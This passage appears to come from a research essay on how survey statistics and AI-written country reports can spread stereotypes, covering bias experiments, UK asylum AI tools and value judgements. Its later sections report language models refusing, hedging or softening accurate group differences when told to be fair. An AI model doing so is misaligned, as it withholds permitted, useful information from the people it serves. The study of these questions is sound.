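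Many people in rich countries think conditions in poorer ones are worse than they are. In 2017 the Swedish foundation Gapminder asked about 12,000 people in 14 countries whether 20%, 50% or 80% of the world's one-year-olds had received a vaccination. Only 13% chose the right answer, 80%. A report on child health could show such readers that conditions are better than they imagined, but their opinion of the people in poorer countries also depends on how they explain the figures.

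### Charts that hide differences within a group

The design of a chart can affect whether readers blame a group for its worse results. Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, showed 329 American online workers a chart of wages among waiting staff from four groups. Some saw bars of each group's average, while others saw a dot for each waiter or waitress, with the average marked, which showed how far the groups overlapped.

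Participants then rated their agreement with possible explanations from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), although the chart contained no evidence for any of them. Some explanations were personal, such as that Group A "likely works harder than Group D", and others were external, such as that Group A probably worked in more expensive restaurants. People who saw the bars agreed with the personal explanations 7.1 points more than people who saw the dots, but agreement with the external explanations did not reliably differ.

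The next three experiments used household income, literacy and life expectancy, and some of the charts showed intervals around the averages. A prediction interval shows the range in which most individuals fall. A confidence interval shows only how uncertain the average is, so it gets narrower as a survey gets larger, however much individuals differ.

| People | Charts compared | Extra agreement with personal explanations (points) | d |
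|---|---|---|---|
| 329 | Bars rather than a dot per person | 7.1 | 0.32 |
| 434 | Average alone rather than with a prediction interval | 7.3 | 0.33 |
| The same 434 | Average alone rather than a dot per person | 5.1 (could be chance) | 0.23 |
| 281 | Confidence interval rather than prediction interval | 5.1 | 0.23 |
| 266 | Equal rather than unequal numbers of dots per group | No reliable difference | – |

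These effects are small. In all four experiments, participants preferred the external explanations by 13 to 16 points on average, although 38% of those in the wage experiment leaned towards agreeing with the personal ones. The questions also suggested explanations to people who might not have thought of any. Only the wage experiment gave clear evidence that the chart affected personal explanations more than external ones. People who saw the shorter intervals may simply have been more willing to agree with anything.

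That comparison still matters for survey reports, because careful reports usually give the shorter kind of interval. WHO's interval of 17.2% to 21.1% for recent partner violence in sub-Saharan Africa describes how well WHO knows the average, but a reader could mistake it for a sign that African women's experiences are much alike. A prediction interval would make little sense here, since each woman either has or hasn't experienced violence, but a report could add that about 81% of the women with a current or former partner had not experienced it recently. Fertility is more like the wages in the experiment, because some women have no children and others have nine. Holder and Xiong tested only charts, so a sentence that gives an average might have a weaker or stronger effect.

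A follow-up study, *Must Be a Tuesday* (Holder and Padilla, 2024), compared ordinary bar charts of death rates from heart and liver disease with charts that emphasised how much the rates varied from place to place within each group. Both designs made viewers feel more vulnerable and more willing to support public health policies, but the geographical charts did more to reduce their tendency to attribute the rates to the people themselves. Viewers from marginalised communities found the charts emotionally taxing. People from a country with a high death rate might react the same way to even a carefully worded report about it.

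### Disparity figures and support for policies

Figures about a disadvantaged group can also make other people less willing to help it. In a 2014 study by the Stanford psychologists Rebecca Hetey and Jennifer Eberhardt, a researcher showed 62 white voters at a railway station near San Francisco a video of prisoners' photographs. In one version 25% of the prisoners were Black, and in the other 45% were. The researcher then asked the voters to sign a petition to make a Californian sentencing law less harsh. Just over half of those who saw the version with fewer Black prisoners signed, compared with 27% of those who saw the other version.

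In the other experiment, 164 New Yorkers read that Black people made up either 40% or 60% of prisoners. A third of those given the lower figure were willing to sign a petition against the police practice of stopping and frisking people in the street, compared with 12% of those given the higher figure.

Hetey and Eberhardt suggest in *The Numbers Don't Speak for Themselves* (2018) that such figures arouse fear and evoke the stereotype linking Black people with crime. Readers may then use the disparity to justify the system that produced it.

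The Californian result depends on a difference of about eight signatures. Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz reported in 2007 that, in a related experiment, white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty after hearing an argument that it was unfair to Black people. Ryden Butler and colleagues repeated that experiment in a study published in 2018 and found no such increase.

In the autumn of 2020, Allison Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues studied how people react to COVID-19's racial disparities. In a survey of 498 white Americans, those who thought the disparities were larger tended to be less afraid of the disease, and people who were less afraid supported precautions less. In a subsequent experiment with 1,505 people, those who read about the disparities and the lasting inequalities behind them were less afraid, had less empathy for people at risk and supported precautions less. Readers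 may have concluded that the disease was mainly a problem for other people. Blaming the people at risk isn't the obvious explanation, because the text attributed the disparities to circumstances.

Readers can react to the same figures in opposite ways, which an average over all readers can hide. In an experiment Allison Harell and Evan Lieberman published in 2021, figures on COVID-19 deaths by race increased support for a strong public health response among white people who already felt warmly towards Black people, but reduced it among white people with colder feelings.

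Readers also have their own ideas about causes. Kroll, Johnson and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Exploratory Qualitative Analysis of Explanations for COVID-19–Related Racial Disparities* that ordinary people often explain such disparities differently from public health experts, and that these explanations can affect the policies they support.

These experiments mainly measured fear, empathy and support for policies. These outcomes are only indirect evidence about stereotypes, since someone can oppose a policy without believing anything new about the people it affects.

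### From American racial groups to foreign countries

All these disparity studies had American participants and were about racial inequality in the United States, so their findings may not apply to a Danish reader of a report on Mali.

Holder and Xiong's work is most likely to apply because most of their charts labelled the groups only with letters. When some charts in the wage experiment named racial groups instead, people agreed less with both personal and external explanations. They may have realised that explaining wages by race was unreasonable, or they may have been hiding their views. A country that readers know almost nothing about is probably more like "Group D" than like a racial group they have learned to discuss carefully, so they may be less guarded about explaining its figures by what its people are like.

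Other differences suggest the opposite. Readers who see a bad figure about a foreign country may blame its government rather than its people. Reactions to prison figures also seem to depend on fear of crime nearby, and few people in Copenhagen feel threatened by violence by husbands in Mali. HIV figures may still frighten readers who expect to meet migrants from the country.

### Ten readers of GPT-2's articles

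One small study has asked people to read generated text about countries. In *Unmasking Nationality Bias*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) mixed GPT-2 articles from their earlier work with press articles and gave them to ten graduate students at Pennsylvania State University. Each student read 60 articles about a country that GPT-2 tended to portray well and 60 about one it tended to portray badly, without knowing where the articles came from. The students rated how each article presented the country, from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). The table gives the share of ratings that were 1 or 2.

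| Countries | Human-written articles | GPT-2's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, France, Ireland, San Marino, United Kingdom | 15% | 23% |
| Afghanistan, Libya, Sierra Leone, Sudan, Tunisia | 39% | 72% |

The gap in the bottom row was widest for Sierra Leone and Tunisia. There was no gap for Afghanistan, because the students rated the press articles just as badly. The students marked GPT-2's articles about the favoured countries as unreasonable, rude or disrespectful 41 times, compared with 11 times for the press articles. For the other five countries, the counts were 47 for GPT-2 and 32 for the press.

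The study's roughly 1,200 ratings give reasonable evidence that the two kinds of article differed in tone. The evidence on individual countries is much weaker, because only two students read about each one and they often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was between 0.18 and 0.38, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

Venkit and colleagues also conclude that the articles shaped the students' perceptions of the countries. To show this, they would have needed to ask the students about the countries beforehand and compare them with similar students who had read only the press articles. The students' answers in interviews afterwards were mixed. One who had read about Libya said the articles largely matched an impression they already had. Another would "probably just believe" such a text without thinking about its source, while a third had formed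 no impression because the source was unknown.

One student said that after reading about terrorism and coups in Tunisia, they rated the Irish articles more favourably than they otherwise would have. A chatbot that ranks countries by a bad outcome could lead readers to make the same kind of contrast.

GPT-2's articles were often ungrammatical, and they focused on war and politics. Students who disliked them were reacting to text very different from a fluent, accurate paragraph on fertility.

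### Learning a bias from a machine

There is stronger evidence that people pick up biases from AI systems, although it isn't about countries. The psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025). In one experiment, people looked briefly at groups of faces and judged whether each group was, on average, more happy or more sad. They answered "sad" 53% of the time, slightly too often. An AI system trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. New participants who saw the system's answers gradually became more inclined to answer "sad". Seeing other people's answers had no comparable effect.

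Another of their experiments used a social stereotype. Participants chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, most of which showed white men. The share of choices that went to white men rose from about 32% to 38%. It didn't rise in a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead.

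Six percentage points is a modest change, but it came from a short session, and some people read generated text every day. The face experiment also shows how a feedback loop could form. If readers pick up a slightly exaggerated view of a country from generated reports and then write about that country, a later model may learn from what they wrote. Nobody has shown that this happens with beliefs about countries.

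People making decisions may follow a biased system much further. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington reported an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often when the recommendations were neutral, but followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. The participants weren't professional recruiters and nobody's job depended on the result, so officials might behave differently.

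### Country information in asylum decisions

Officials who decide asylum claims have to judge whether applicants would be in danger in their home country. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, writes country notes to help them. Since July 2025 all its asylum caseworkers have also had a chatbot called Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarises the relevant notes. A separate tool summarises applicants' interviews. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but much of its evidence comes from ministers' letters and the Home Office's replies to information requests.

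The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives an error rate for the interview tool but not for the country tool. Specialists checked all the interview summaries before caseworkers used them and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. Fifty caseworkers tried the country tool in late 2024 and spent on average 37 minutes less per case on country research than a comparison group. Of the 39 who answered a survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately. Their confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, since a caseworker who hasn't read the whole note will seldom notice what a summary has left out.

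Later checks of the interview summaries had worse results. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) reports that specialists sampled 203 summaries, about 0.3% of the estimated total, between April and July 2026, and that 22% failed. A second stage of review covered 56 summaries, and 30 of them failed.

The 22% and the 9% may not be comparable because the criteria for rejecting a summary differ. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Illingworth (2026) explains in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that a summary now fails if it is no use for getting to know the case or scores badly on factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score on that alone can't make it fail.

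The country tool gets even less scrutiny. It has no continuing quality check, and a minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing had stopped. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the official inspector's report, describes the tool's effectiveness and reliability as "varied". In the inspectorate's survey, 38% of 252 caseworkers had used it. Just over half of those who gave an opinion on their AI tools agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. Inspectors also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters.

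Caseworkers relied on short country summaries before they had language models. In 2011 John Vine, then the chief inspector, found that they were using policy documents as a quick guide to a country, even though the documents did not accurately reflect the full situation there. Open Rights Group argues in *Automating the hostile environment* that the chatbot now summarises summaries, because the country notes already condense other sources.

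As a safeguard, the Home Office still requires caseworkers to open the full country note. They probably used to spend some of the 37 minutes saved searching, but if they spent the rest reading, the safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Illingworth makes the same point about the interview tool. The pilot found no sign that the country tool changed the quality of decisions or affected nationalities differently, but it was small, and nobody examined the summaries for stereotypes. The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that AI has summarised information about their country, so they have little chance to object.

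A negative picture of a country can sometimes help an applicant. A woman who has fled a violent husband may need the report to state plainly how common such violence is and how seldom the police act. A summary that softened those facts to avoid offence could make her lose the case. But the same report may lead an official to find a man from that country less believable or more threatening. National averages can hurt either of them if conditions in their home region are different.

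In October 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it had completed a pilot in which immigration officers practised interviewing refugees played by an AI system. Nguyen and colleagues worry that such characters could misrepresent people's lives and spread ideas about "worthy" and "unworthy" immigrants. In their own study, models writing short stories set in the United States tended to cast Kenyans and Haitians as patients. They didn't examine the department's characters, so there is no evidence that those were stereotyped.

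The worry is reasonable, however, because officers practise partly to learn what a typical case sounds like. If most of the invented refugees from one country tell much the same story, a real applicant with a different one may seem less credible.

### Whether laboratory effects reach real decisions

Cesario argues that psychologists can't use laboratory experiments on stereotyping to explain unequal outcomes in the real world. Participants in such experiments often know nothing about a person except their group. In studies of police shootings, for instance, students look at pictures of armed and unarmed men and press a button to shoot or not, with much less information than a real officer would have.

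Experimenters also present the groups as identical in every other way, although real groups may get different results because they behave differently. Researchers rarely check whether the conditions that produce bias in the laboratory exist where people make real decisions. Cesario concludes that psychologists should abandon this tradition of research.

The objection is weaker against experiments on readers. Holder and Xiong's participants had only a chart to go on, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar country may similarly have only a paragraph. The objection is much stronger against the assumption that a seven-point difference on an agreement scale will affect how officials treat applicants, because a caseworker has an interview transcript that can run to more than 50 pages.

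Defenders can reply that the experiments are meant to show that a cause can operate, not how much it matters in a particular office. They can also point to tests on real decision-makers. In 2017 Lincoln Quillian and colleagues combined the results of 24 field experiments in which American employers received applications from equally qualified people of different races. White applicants got positive responses 36% more often than Black applicants, although at that stage the employers also had little information about each person.

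The outcome of an asylum case depends partly on who decides it. The study *Refugee Roulette* (2007) found that in Miami's immigration court one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the applicants are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the judges may have disagreed about the law or the standard of proof, so the gap doesn't show that they held different beliefs about Colombians.

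Cesario accepts that stereotypes can affect judgements when information about the individual is unclear and the decision-maker lacks the motivation or ability to resist them. He also allows that bias may enter earlier in the chain of events. Asylum work may meet both conditions. Applicants often can't prove what happened to them, so officials compare their stories with what they know about the country, and a country summary can influence which questions an official asks. In the inspectorate's survey, 84% of caseworkers said that senior managers put quantity first, and 77% disagreed that the two-hour target allowed enough time for a thorough interview. A stereotype about a country could plausibly affect a decision under such pressure, but neither the Home Office's pilot nor the inspection tested whether one had.

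## Which value judgements the warning rules out

Asylum caseworkers have to make value judgements. They decide whether the harm an applicant fears is serious enough to count as persecution, and whether the police in the applicant's country protect people well enough. Read literally, TaTA's request that users not take its outputs "to make value judgments" would rule out relying on a generated sentence for either decision.

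Gehrmann and colleagues may have meant only that researchers shouldn't draw conclusions about countries from the output of experimental models, since their sentence is about the "intended academic use" of the dataset. That would have been good advice, because the best model's sentences failed the basic checks more than half the time. But it would no longer apply once models became accurate, whereas the worry about stereotypes would remain. The team was also less strict in its instructions to annotators, which allowed "the result merits further study" as an inference from a table, although that is a judgement about what is worth doing.

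### Conditions, policies and peoples

A value judgement is a claim that something is good, bad, better or worse. Someone who reads a survey report may be judging any of three things:

| Object of the judgement | Example | What the reader needs besides the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A condition | "Far too many women in X die in childbirth" | A standard for how many is too many |
| A policy or government | "The midwife programme failed" | Evidence of what would have happened without the programme |
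| A people | "They don't care about their women" | Evidence about conduct and motives, and a reason to extend the blame to everyone |

Almost everyone agrees that it is bad when women die in childbirth. Governments have written such judgements into the UN's development goals, under which every country should reduce deaths before the age of five to 25 or fewer per 1,000 births by 2030. Jordan's rate fell from 39 in 1990 to 19 in the latest figures, which meets the target. Anyone who compares a DHS table with the target is making a value judgement that the surveys exist to inform.

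Judgements about policy need more evidence. Fertility in Malawi fell while the use of contraception rose, but an official crediting a family planning programme has to show that fertility wouldn't have fallen as far without it. This is a reason to make such judgements carefully rather than forbid them, since a general ban would mostly help governments whose programmes don't work.

Judgements about practices such as female genital cutting are harder to classify. A person can condemn the practice for what it does to girls without condemning the people of a country where it is common, and some of its fiercest opponents are women who went through it. That judgement is about a condition, but it becomes a judgement of a people when the speaker treats the practice as proof of what "they" are like.

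### The argument for a narrower rule

A narrower rule would allow the first two kinds of judgement and forbid only judgements of a people.

1. A group's rate does not establish what any particular member has done.
2. What people have done does not establish why they did it.
3. Neither their conduct nor its causes establish what a people is worth.
4. So nobody can reach a verdict on a people from a survey figure alone.

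The first premise, which rules out what many writers loosely call the ecological fallacy, is open to objection when rates are close to 100%. In Somalia's 2020 health survey, 99% of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone female genital cutting. A midwife abroad who assumes that a new Somali patient has probably undergone it is being sensible, and may give better care as a result. But she can infer from the figure only what somebody did to the patient, not who arranged it or whether the patient would want it for her own daughter. The premise would be false for conduct that was almost universal, but few figures in the surveys describe such conduct.

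Another objection is that institutions routinely treat people according to group rates. Car insurers charge young drivers more, although most of them won't crash this year. But an insurer can price this risk without believing that any particular customer drives badly, whereas someone who calls a man violent because of where he comes from is making a claim about that man.

The second premise holds even though the surveys also collect evidence about motives. DHS interviewers ask people whether a husband is justified in beating his wife for reasons such as burning the food, and in several countries more than half of the women interviewed have agreed with at least one reason. These answers are evidence that social norms matter, but interviewers had to ask about the norm separately because the rate of violence didn't reveal it. The existence of a norm also doesn't settle who is to blame, since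 many of the people who hold it are women whom it harms.

The usual defence of the third premise comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains Hume's law, which holds that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". A valid argument for an evaluative conclusion needs at least one evaluative premise, even if it is only implicit. "30% of women report violence" is not an evaluative statement, so a value judgement about the men of X does not follow from it.

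Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some value judgements follow from facts alone. She said that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to criticise it. By the same reasoning, if a man beats his wife to frighten her, it follows that he is cruel, without any added moral premise.

A common reply to Foot is that her reasoning would force anyone who accepted that a dance was an overt sexual display to condemn it as lewd, yet plenty of people accept the description and see nothing wrong with the dance. Foot's defenders can answer that the dance may be lewd whether or not those people like the word, just as a dried plum is a prune whatever anyone calls it. Philosophers haven't settled the matter, but the argument about survey reports doesn't depend on the answer, because even if Foot is right, the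 cruelty is in the man or in what he did. Condemning the people of X would also mean condemning the men who have never hit anyone and the women who were hit.

A more determined opponent can supply the missing premise, for example that a people is worse if more of its husbands are violent. Hume's law doesn't show that this premise is false, only that the conclusion doesn't follow without it. But anyone who adopts the premise has to apply it everywhere. By WHO's estimates, it would rank Hungarians level with Malians, and few of those who would use it against Malians would accept that. Someone who did accept it would still have to explain what "worse" means beyond the number of violent husbands, which the report has already given.

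The argument rules out blaming a whole community without evidence that it shares responsibility. A historian with evidence about laws, institutions and public opinion might still make a good case that a whole community shared responsibility for something.

### Whether a description can be free of values

The narrower rule assumes that a report can at least describe a condition without judging it. The surveys' own vocabulary makes that difficult. Philosophers call words such as "rude" and "cruel" thick terms, because they combine a description with an evaluation, unlike thin terms such as "bad", which describe very little. Several of the DHS's standard measures have thick names:

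| Term | Roughly what the surveys count | Judgement in the word |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet need for family planning | Women who could conceive, want no child for at least two years and use no contraception | These women need contraception, even if they don't want to use it |
| Physical violence | Acts by a husband or partner, from a slap to an attack with a weapon | A single slap belongs in the same category as the rest |
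| Empowerment | Often, whether married women take part in decisions about their health care, large purchases and family visits | Taking part is better than leaving the decision to a husband |

Most readers of this table will probably agree with the judgements about slaps and decisions, but they are still judgements. "Unmet need" is more contentious because it covers women who avoid contraception for religious reasons or for fear of side effects. A model that copies the phrase from a table's title reports the table accurately but also repeats the judgement in the surveys that those women need contraception.

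In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One example is "Women in X who married before 18 report more violence". A survey could refute this claim, but researchers would first have to decide which acts count as violence. Alexandrova notes that other philosophers had already found such value judgements in research on rape, spousal abuse and unemployment. The World Health Organization's founding definition of health, as complete physical, mental and social well-being, also contains a value judgement.

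Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from more familiar ways that values enter science. The founders of a survey may decide to study fertility because they think it matters, and interviewers may follow ethical rules when they ask about violence. Neither affects what the resulting numbers mean.

Another of these ways, which philosophers call inductive risk, matters more for reports. Richard Rudner argued in the 1950s, and Heather Douglas has argued more recently, that the evidence a scientist should require before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For instance, fairly little evidence that a drug causes heart attacks can be enough to act on. WHO's estimate of lifetime partner violence in South Sudan, 54.3%, could plausibly be more than 20 percentage points too high or too low. Whether a report should state that "more than half" of women who have had a partner have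 experienced it depends partly on which error would be worse. The statement unfairly damages the country's reputation if the true rate is lower, but if the rate really is that high and the report plays it down, a donor may decide not to pay for shelters.

Defenders of value-free science have good answers to some of this. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can state how probable each one is and leave the decision to the people who have to act. For South Sudan, that would mean giving the estimate with its interval and leaving out "more than half". Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that scientists still have to accept that the probability is what they say it is. That is true, but that choice usually matters much less than the choice of a headline.

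Ernest Nagel's defence, which Alexandrova discusses, deals with thick terms by distinguishing appraising from estimating. Appraising means endorsing an ideal and judging whether something meets it, while estimating means judging how far something has the features that belong to the ideal. In Nagel's example, a physiologist can establish that an animal is anaemic without saying whether that is bad. Similarly, a report can state that 30% of women have experienced physical violence as the survey defines it, and a reader who thinks the definition too broad can still use the number.

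The distinction works less well when people disagree about the standard. Someone had to decide that a slap counts as violence, and a statistician who only estimates still relies on that judgement. Alexandrova therefore wants to keep mixed claims in science, but to make their value assumptions explicit, check whether results hold up when people disagree about those assumptions, and consult the people concerned. In The Brains Blog's *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she argues that legitimacy depends on making such judgements openly and including the relevant parties, not on finding the one true definition. StereoTales asked only people in Britain which associations are harmful, which by that standard is a poor way to learn what offends Kenyans.

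The value-free ideal still seems useful to aim for, even if nobody can reach it. People with opposite views on abortion or contraception can use the same fertility table, and they would lose something important if statisticians wrote their own views into it. Replacing "unmet need" with the words in the middle column of the table makes the sentence longer, but a reader who opposes contraception could then accept it as true. Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, argue that language models inevitably express value judgements because all wording carries values. That is right in a weak sense, but the values in a definition of violence are very different from a judgement about the men of a country, and a rule can forbid that judgement without pretending that the definition is neutral.

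### When caution does harm

A writer who is afraid of stereotyping a country may say too little about it. South Africa's response to AIDS is an extreme example. In 2001 President Thabo Mbeki complained publicly that people were portraying Africans as promiscuous carriers of germs. He had also questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs. Researchers at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay had led to more than 330,000 deaths. The people who died for lack of treatment were among those the stereotype insulted. Denying the cause of a disease is much worse than describing it vaguely, so the case doesn't show that a softened report would kill anyone.

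Vagueness about violence can do similar harm on a smaller scale. If a report states only that families in X "face challenges", a charity can't use it to argue for shelters, and a woman whose husband hits her doesn't learn how many others are in her position.

There is some evidence that language models lean towards this kind of caution. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 earlier tests of fairness in language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by treating all groups alike. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to measure what they call difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to. The right answer picks out one group in half of the questions and treats both groups the same in the rest. Some questions are descriptive, such as whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the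 higher share of Christians in 2010. Others are normative and depend on values, such as whether more effort should go into recruiting Black Americans to an occupation.

Difference awareness is the share of questions that call for picking a group on which the model picks the right one. Contextual awareness is lower when the model also picks groups on questions that don't call for it. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for one, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200), or 0.75. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom got above 0.75 on either measure.

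A wrong answer about Togo may only show that a model doesn't know much about the country. More worryingly, difference awareness fell in nearly every case when Wang and colleagues added instructions to be unbiased. Some models had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed their answer to neither sex when told to be fair, so ignorance can't explain the error. A user who asks for a country report and adds "avoid stereotypes" might similarly get one that plays down a real difference in death rates, though nobody seems to have tested this.

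The exception was a set of questions about which of two religious groups from a given country could more reasonably claim asylum in the United States. The instructions tended to help there, perhaps because they led models to choose one group instead of denying asylum to both. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences had the opposite problem, because they also led models to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't have.

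The tests date from late 2024, but newer models have some of the same problems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, gave ten models the normative questions and found that they tended to default to equal treatment. Asking a model whether the difference between the groups mattered before asking for its answer produced the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But the first step was badly calibrated. GPT-5.6 Luna answered that the difference mattered in 97% of the questions about recruitment and 11% of those about cultural appropriation, when the correct share was 50% in both. These questions are about American controversies, so they are weak evidence about how a model would describe Mali.

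In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to recognise when group differences were relevant. The models' answers improved, but some of their explanations became more harmful. In the paper's example, a model correctly accepts that a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when it hires a director of religious education, but explains that Catholics have superior moral understanding. The narrower rule forbids this step from a claim about a job to a judgement about the worth of a people. A further round of training removed most of these cases. On 280 realistic questions about medicine, law, policy and education, the full method also cut refusals by Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, from 34.3% to 3.0%.

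### Refusing and hedging about national groups

An outright refusal is easier to detect than a vague answer, but it isn't always a mistake. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked two models to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 times in English and never in Swahili, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never refused in either. Most of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. The researchers regard these as false refusals that harm groups "through silence". But the sentences had openings such as "A [group] tends to", which all but require a generic statement, and the study's automated judge found stereotypes in 43% of GPT-5.2's English completions. Declining to finish such a sentence is reasonable, though GPT-5.2's lack of similar caution in Swahili is hard to defend.

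Refusals also vary by country. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), models had to name the emotion that a person of a given nationality would feel in a situation. They refused more often for countries such as North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Afghanistan, particularly when the situation involved family or friends. Much of the DHS also covers family life, so a similar pattern would affect reports generated from its tables. However, Llama 3.2 produced most of the refusals, and GPT-4o-mini produced none.

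More recent results are mixed. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked models to predict how someone from a given country would answer World Values Survey questions. GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer 96.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 79.0%. When the question named no country, Gemini gave usable answers 85.1% of the time, and the researchers attribute its missing answers largely to refusals on questions that did name one. Gemini's refusals were concentrated in Arabic, which suggests that language may matter too.

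Hedging is a subtler form of caution. Javed and colleagues asked seven models whether people from 205 national and stateless groups should have rights such as a fair hearing or freedom from slavery. They counted an answer as hedging if it brought in an opposing view without rejecting it. Across 23 questions per group, Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 2.4%. In four of the seven models, hedging depended significantly on which group the question named. The models hedged most often about the right to take part in elections and never about torture or slavery.

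Some of these answers may have been sensible, because the right to return to a country can raise real disputes about who belongs there. "At least once" is also an easy threshold to meet. Still, the study shows a problem with any blanket rule against value judgements. Such a rule would require a model to stay neutral on whether women in a certain country have a right to safety, and that neutrality would fail those women.

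None of these tests gave a model a survey table to summarise. Refusals are probably rarer when the figures are already in the prompt, so the larger risk in country reports may be soft wording, which is harder to count than refusals.

### One sentence and three users

Suppose a chatbot produces this sentence from a survey of country X: *In 2023, 40% of women aged 20 to 24 had married or begun living with a partner before they turned 18.* The sentence is accurate and gives the year and the age group. It avoids the thick term "child marriage" and makes no claim about husbands or parents. (It does combine a girl of 17 who moved in with a classmate and a girl of 12 whose father chose a man of 40.)

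The health ministry of X reads the sentence, decides that 40% is far too high and sets a target of 20%. This is a value judgement about a condition, and the survey is meant to inform such judgements. The ministry may also want to know whether a 2021 law that raised the marriage age has worked. The figure is of little use for that, since a woman of 24 who married at 15 did so nine years before the survey. If the ministry still uses the figure to declare the law a failure, that is the ministry's mistake. But if the chatbot had written that "40% of girls in X now marry before 18", the mistake would be in the text, because it would have presented past marriages as a current rate.

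An asylum officer in another country reads the same sentence while considering the claim of a 16-year-old girl who says her father plans to marry her to an older man. The figure makes her story plausible but doesn't prove it, and a figure of 4% wouldn't have disproved it. The officer still has to judge whether a forced marriage would be persecution, and it is right that the officer does so. But if the rate in the girl's home region were 75%, and the chatbot had this number but left it out of a summary meant for her case, the summary would be partly at fault even though every word in it was true.

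The following week, a man from X applies for asylum because of his political activity, and the officer remembers the 40% and finds him less trustworthy. The sentence has not changed. The officer is at fault for using a figure about women's ages at marriage to judge the character of a man whose own marriage, if he has one, may not be covered by the survey.

An anti-immigration campaign prints the chatbot's sentence on a leaflet, above a photograph of men from X, and uses the headline to ask readers whether they want these men living near their daughters. The figure doesn't count men, and it doesn't describe the people who emigrate, some of whom may have left to escape such a marriage. The campaign is to blame for the leaflet's message because it added the headline and the photograph that convey it. If the chatbot had written "families in X marry off their daughters", it would share the blame,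 because the campaign could have quoted the stereotype instead of supplying it.

The same campaign could use the figure to argue that its country should not recognise marriages that people under 18 enter into abroad. The narrower rule permits this judgement because it is about policy, and who makes it doesn't turn it into a stereotype.

A cautious developer might have the chatbot write only that "some women in X marry young", so that the leaflet's designers can't use the sentence. But the ministry couldn't set a target from that, and the girl's lawyer would have little to show the asylum officer. The campaign could still look up the 40% in the published survey.

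## Limits built into the system that writes the report

A developer can restrict what a system writes without making the report vague. The system can check each sentence against the data table, insert the numbers into prewritten sentences, or send its drafts to people in the country concerned. Researchers have tested several of these limits, but mostly for accuracy, so their effect on stereotypes is often uncertain.

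### Checking sentences against the table

Most of the work has focused on keeping text to what the table supports, which guards against invented figures. In 2022, TaTA's best model, the largest version of Google's multilingual mT5, wrote sentences that were both understandable and attributable to the table only 44% of the time. Human annotators had to judge this because most standard automatic metrics compare a sentence with human-written references. These metrics can give a low score to a true sentence about a different row of the table and a high score to a near-copy of a reference with one wrong number.

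Gehrmann and colleagues found that no standard score they tried had a correlation above 0.16 with the annotators' verdicts. They therefore created a new score, STATA, by training another copy of mT5 to predict from a flattened table and a sentence whether annotators had accepted the sentence. On new tables, STATA's correlation with the annotators' verdicts was 0.66, compared with 0.53 for a version that used the human references instead of the table. By STATA, Swahili was the best single language to train a model on for use in the others, but the team would have reached a different answer using the standard scores.

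In *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, Haussmann (2025) had smaller models plan each sentence as a list of questions and answers before writing it. The average score on a retrained STATA metric rose from 0.513 to 0.523 in English but fell from 0.552 to 0.542 across eight languages, partly because machine translation had introduced errors into the plans. Haussmann couldn't afford human evaluators, and a change of 0.01 on an imperfect metric is weak evidence that planning helped or hurt. Some of the models' sentences still reported that a share had "increased from 15 percent to 15 percent".

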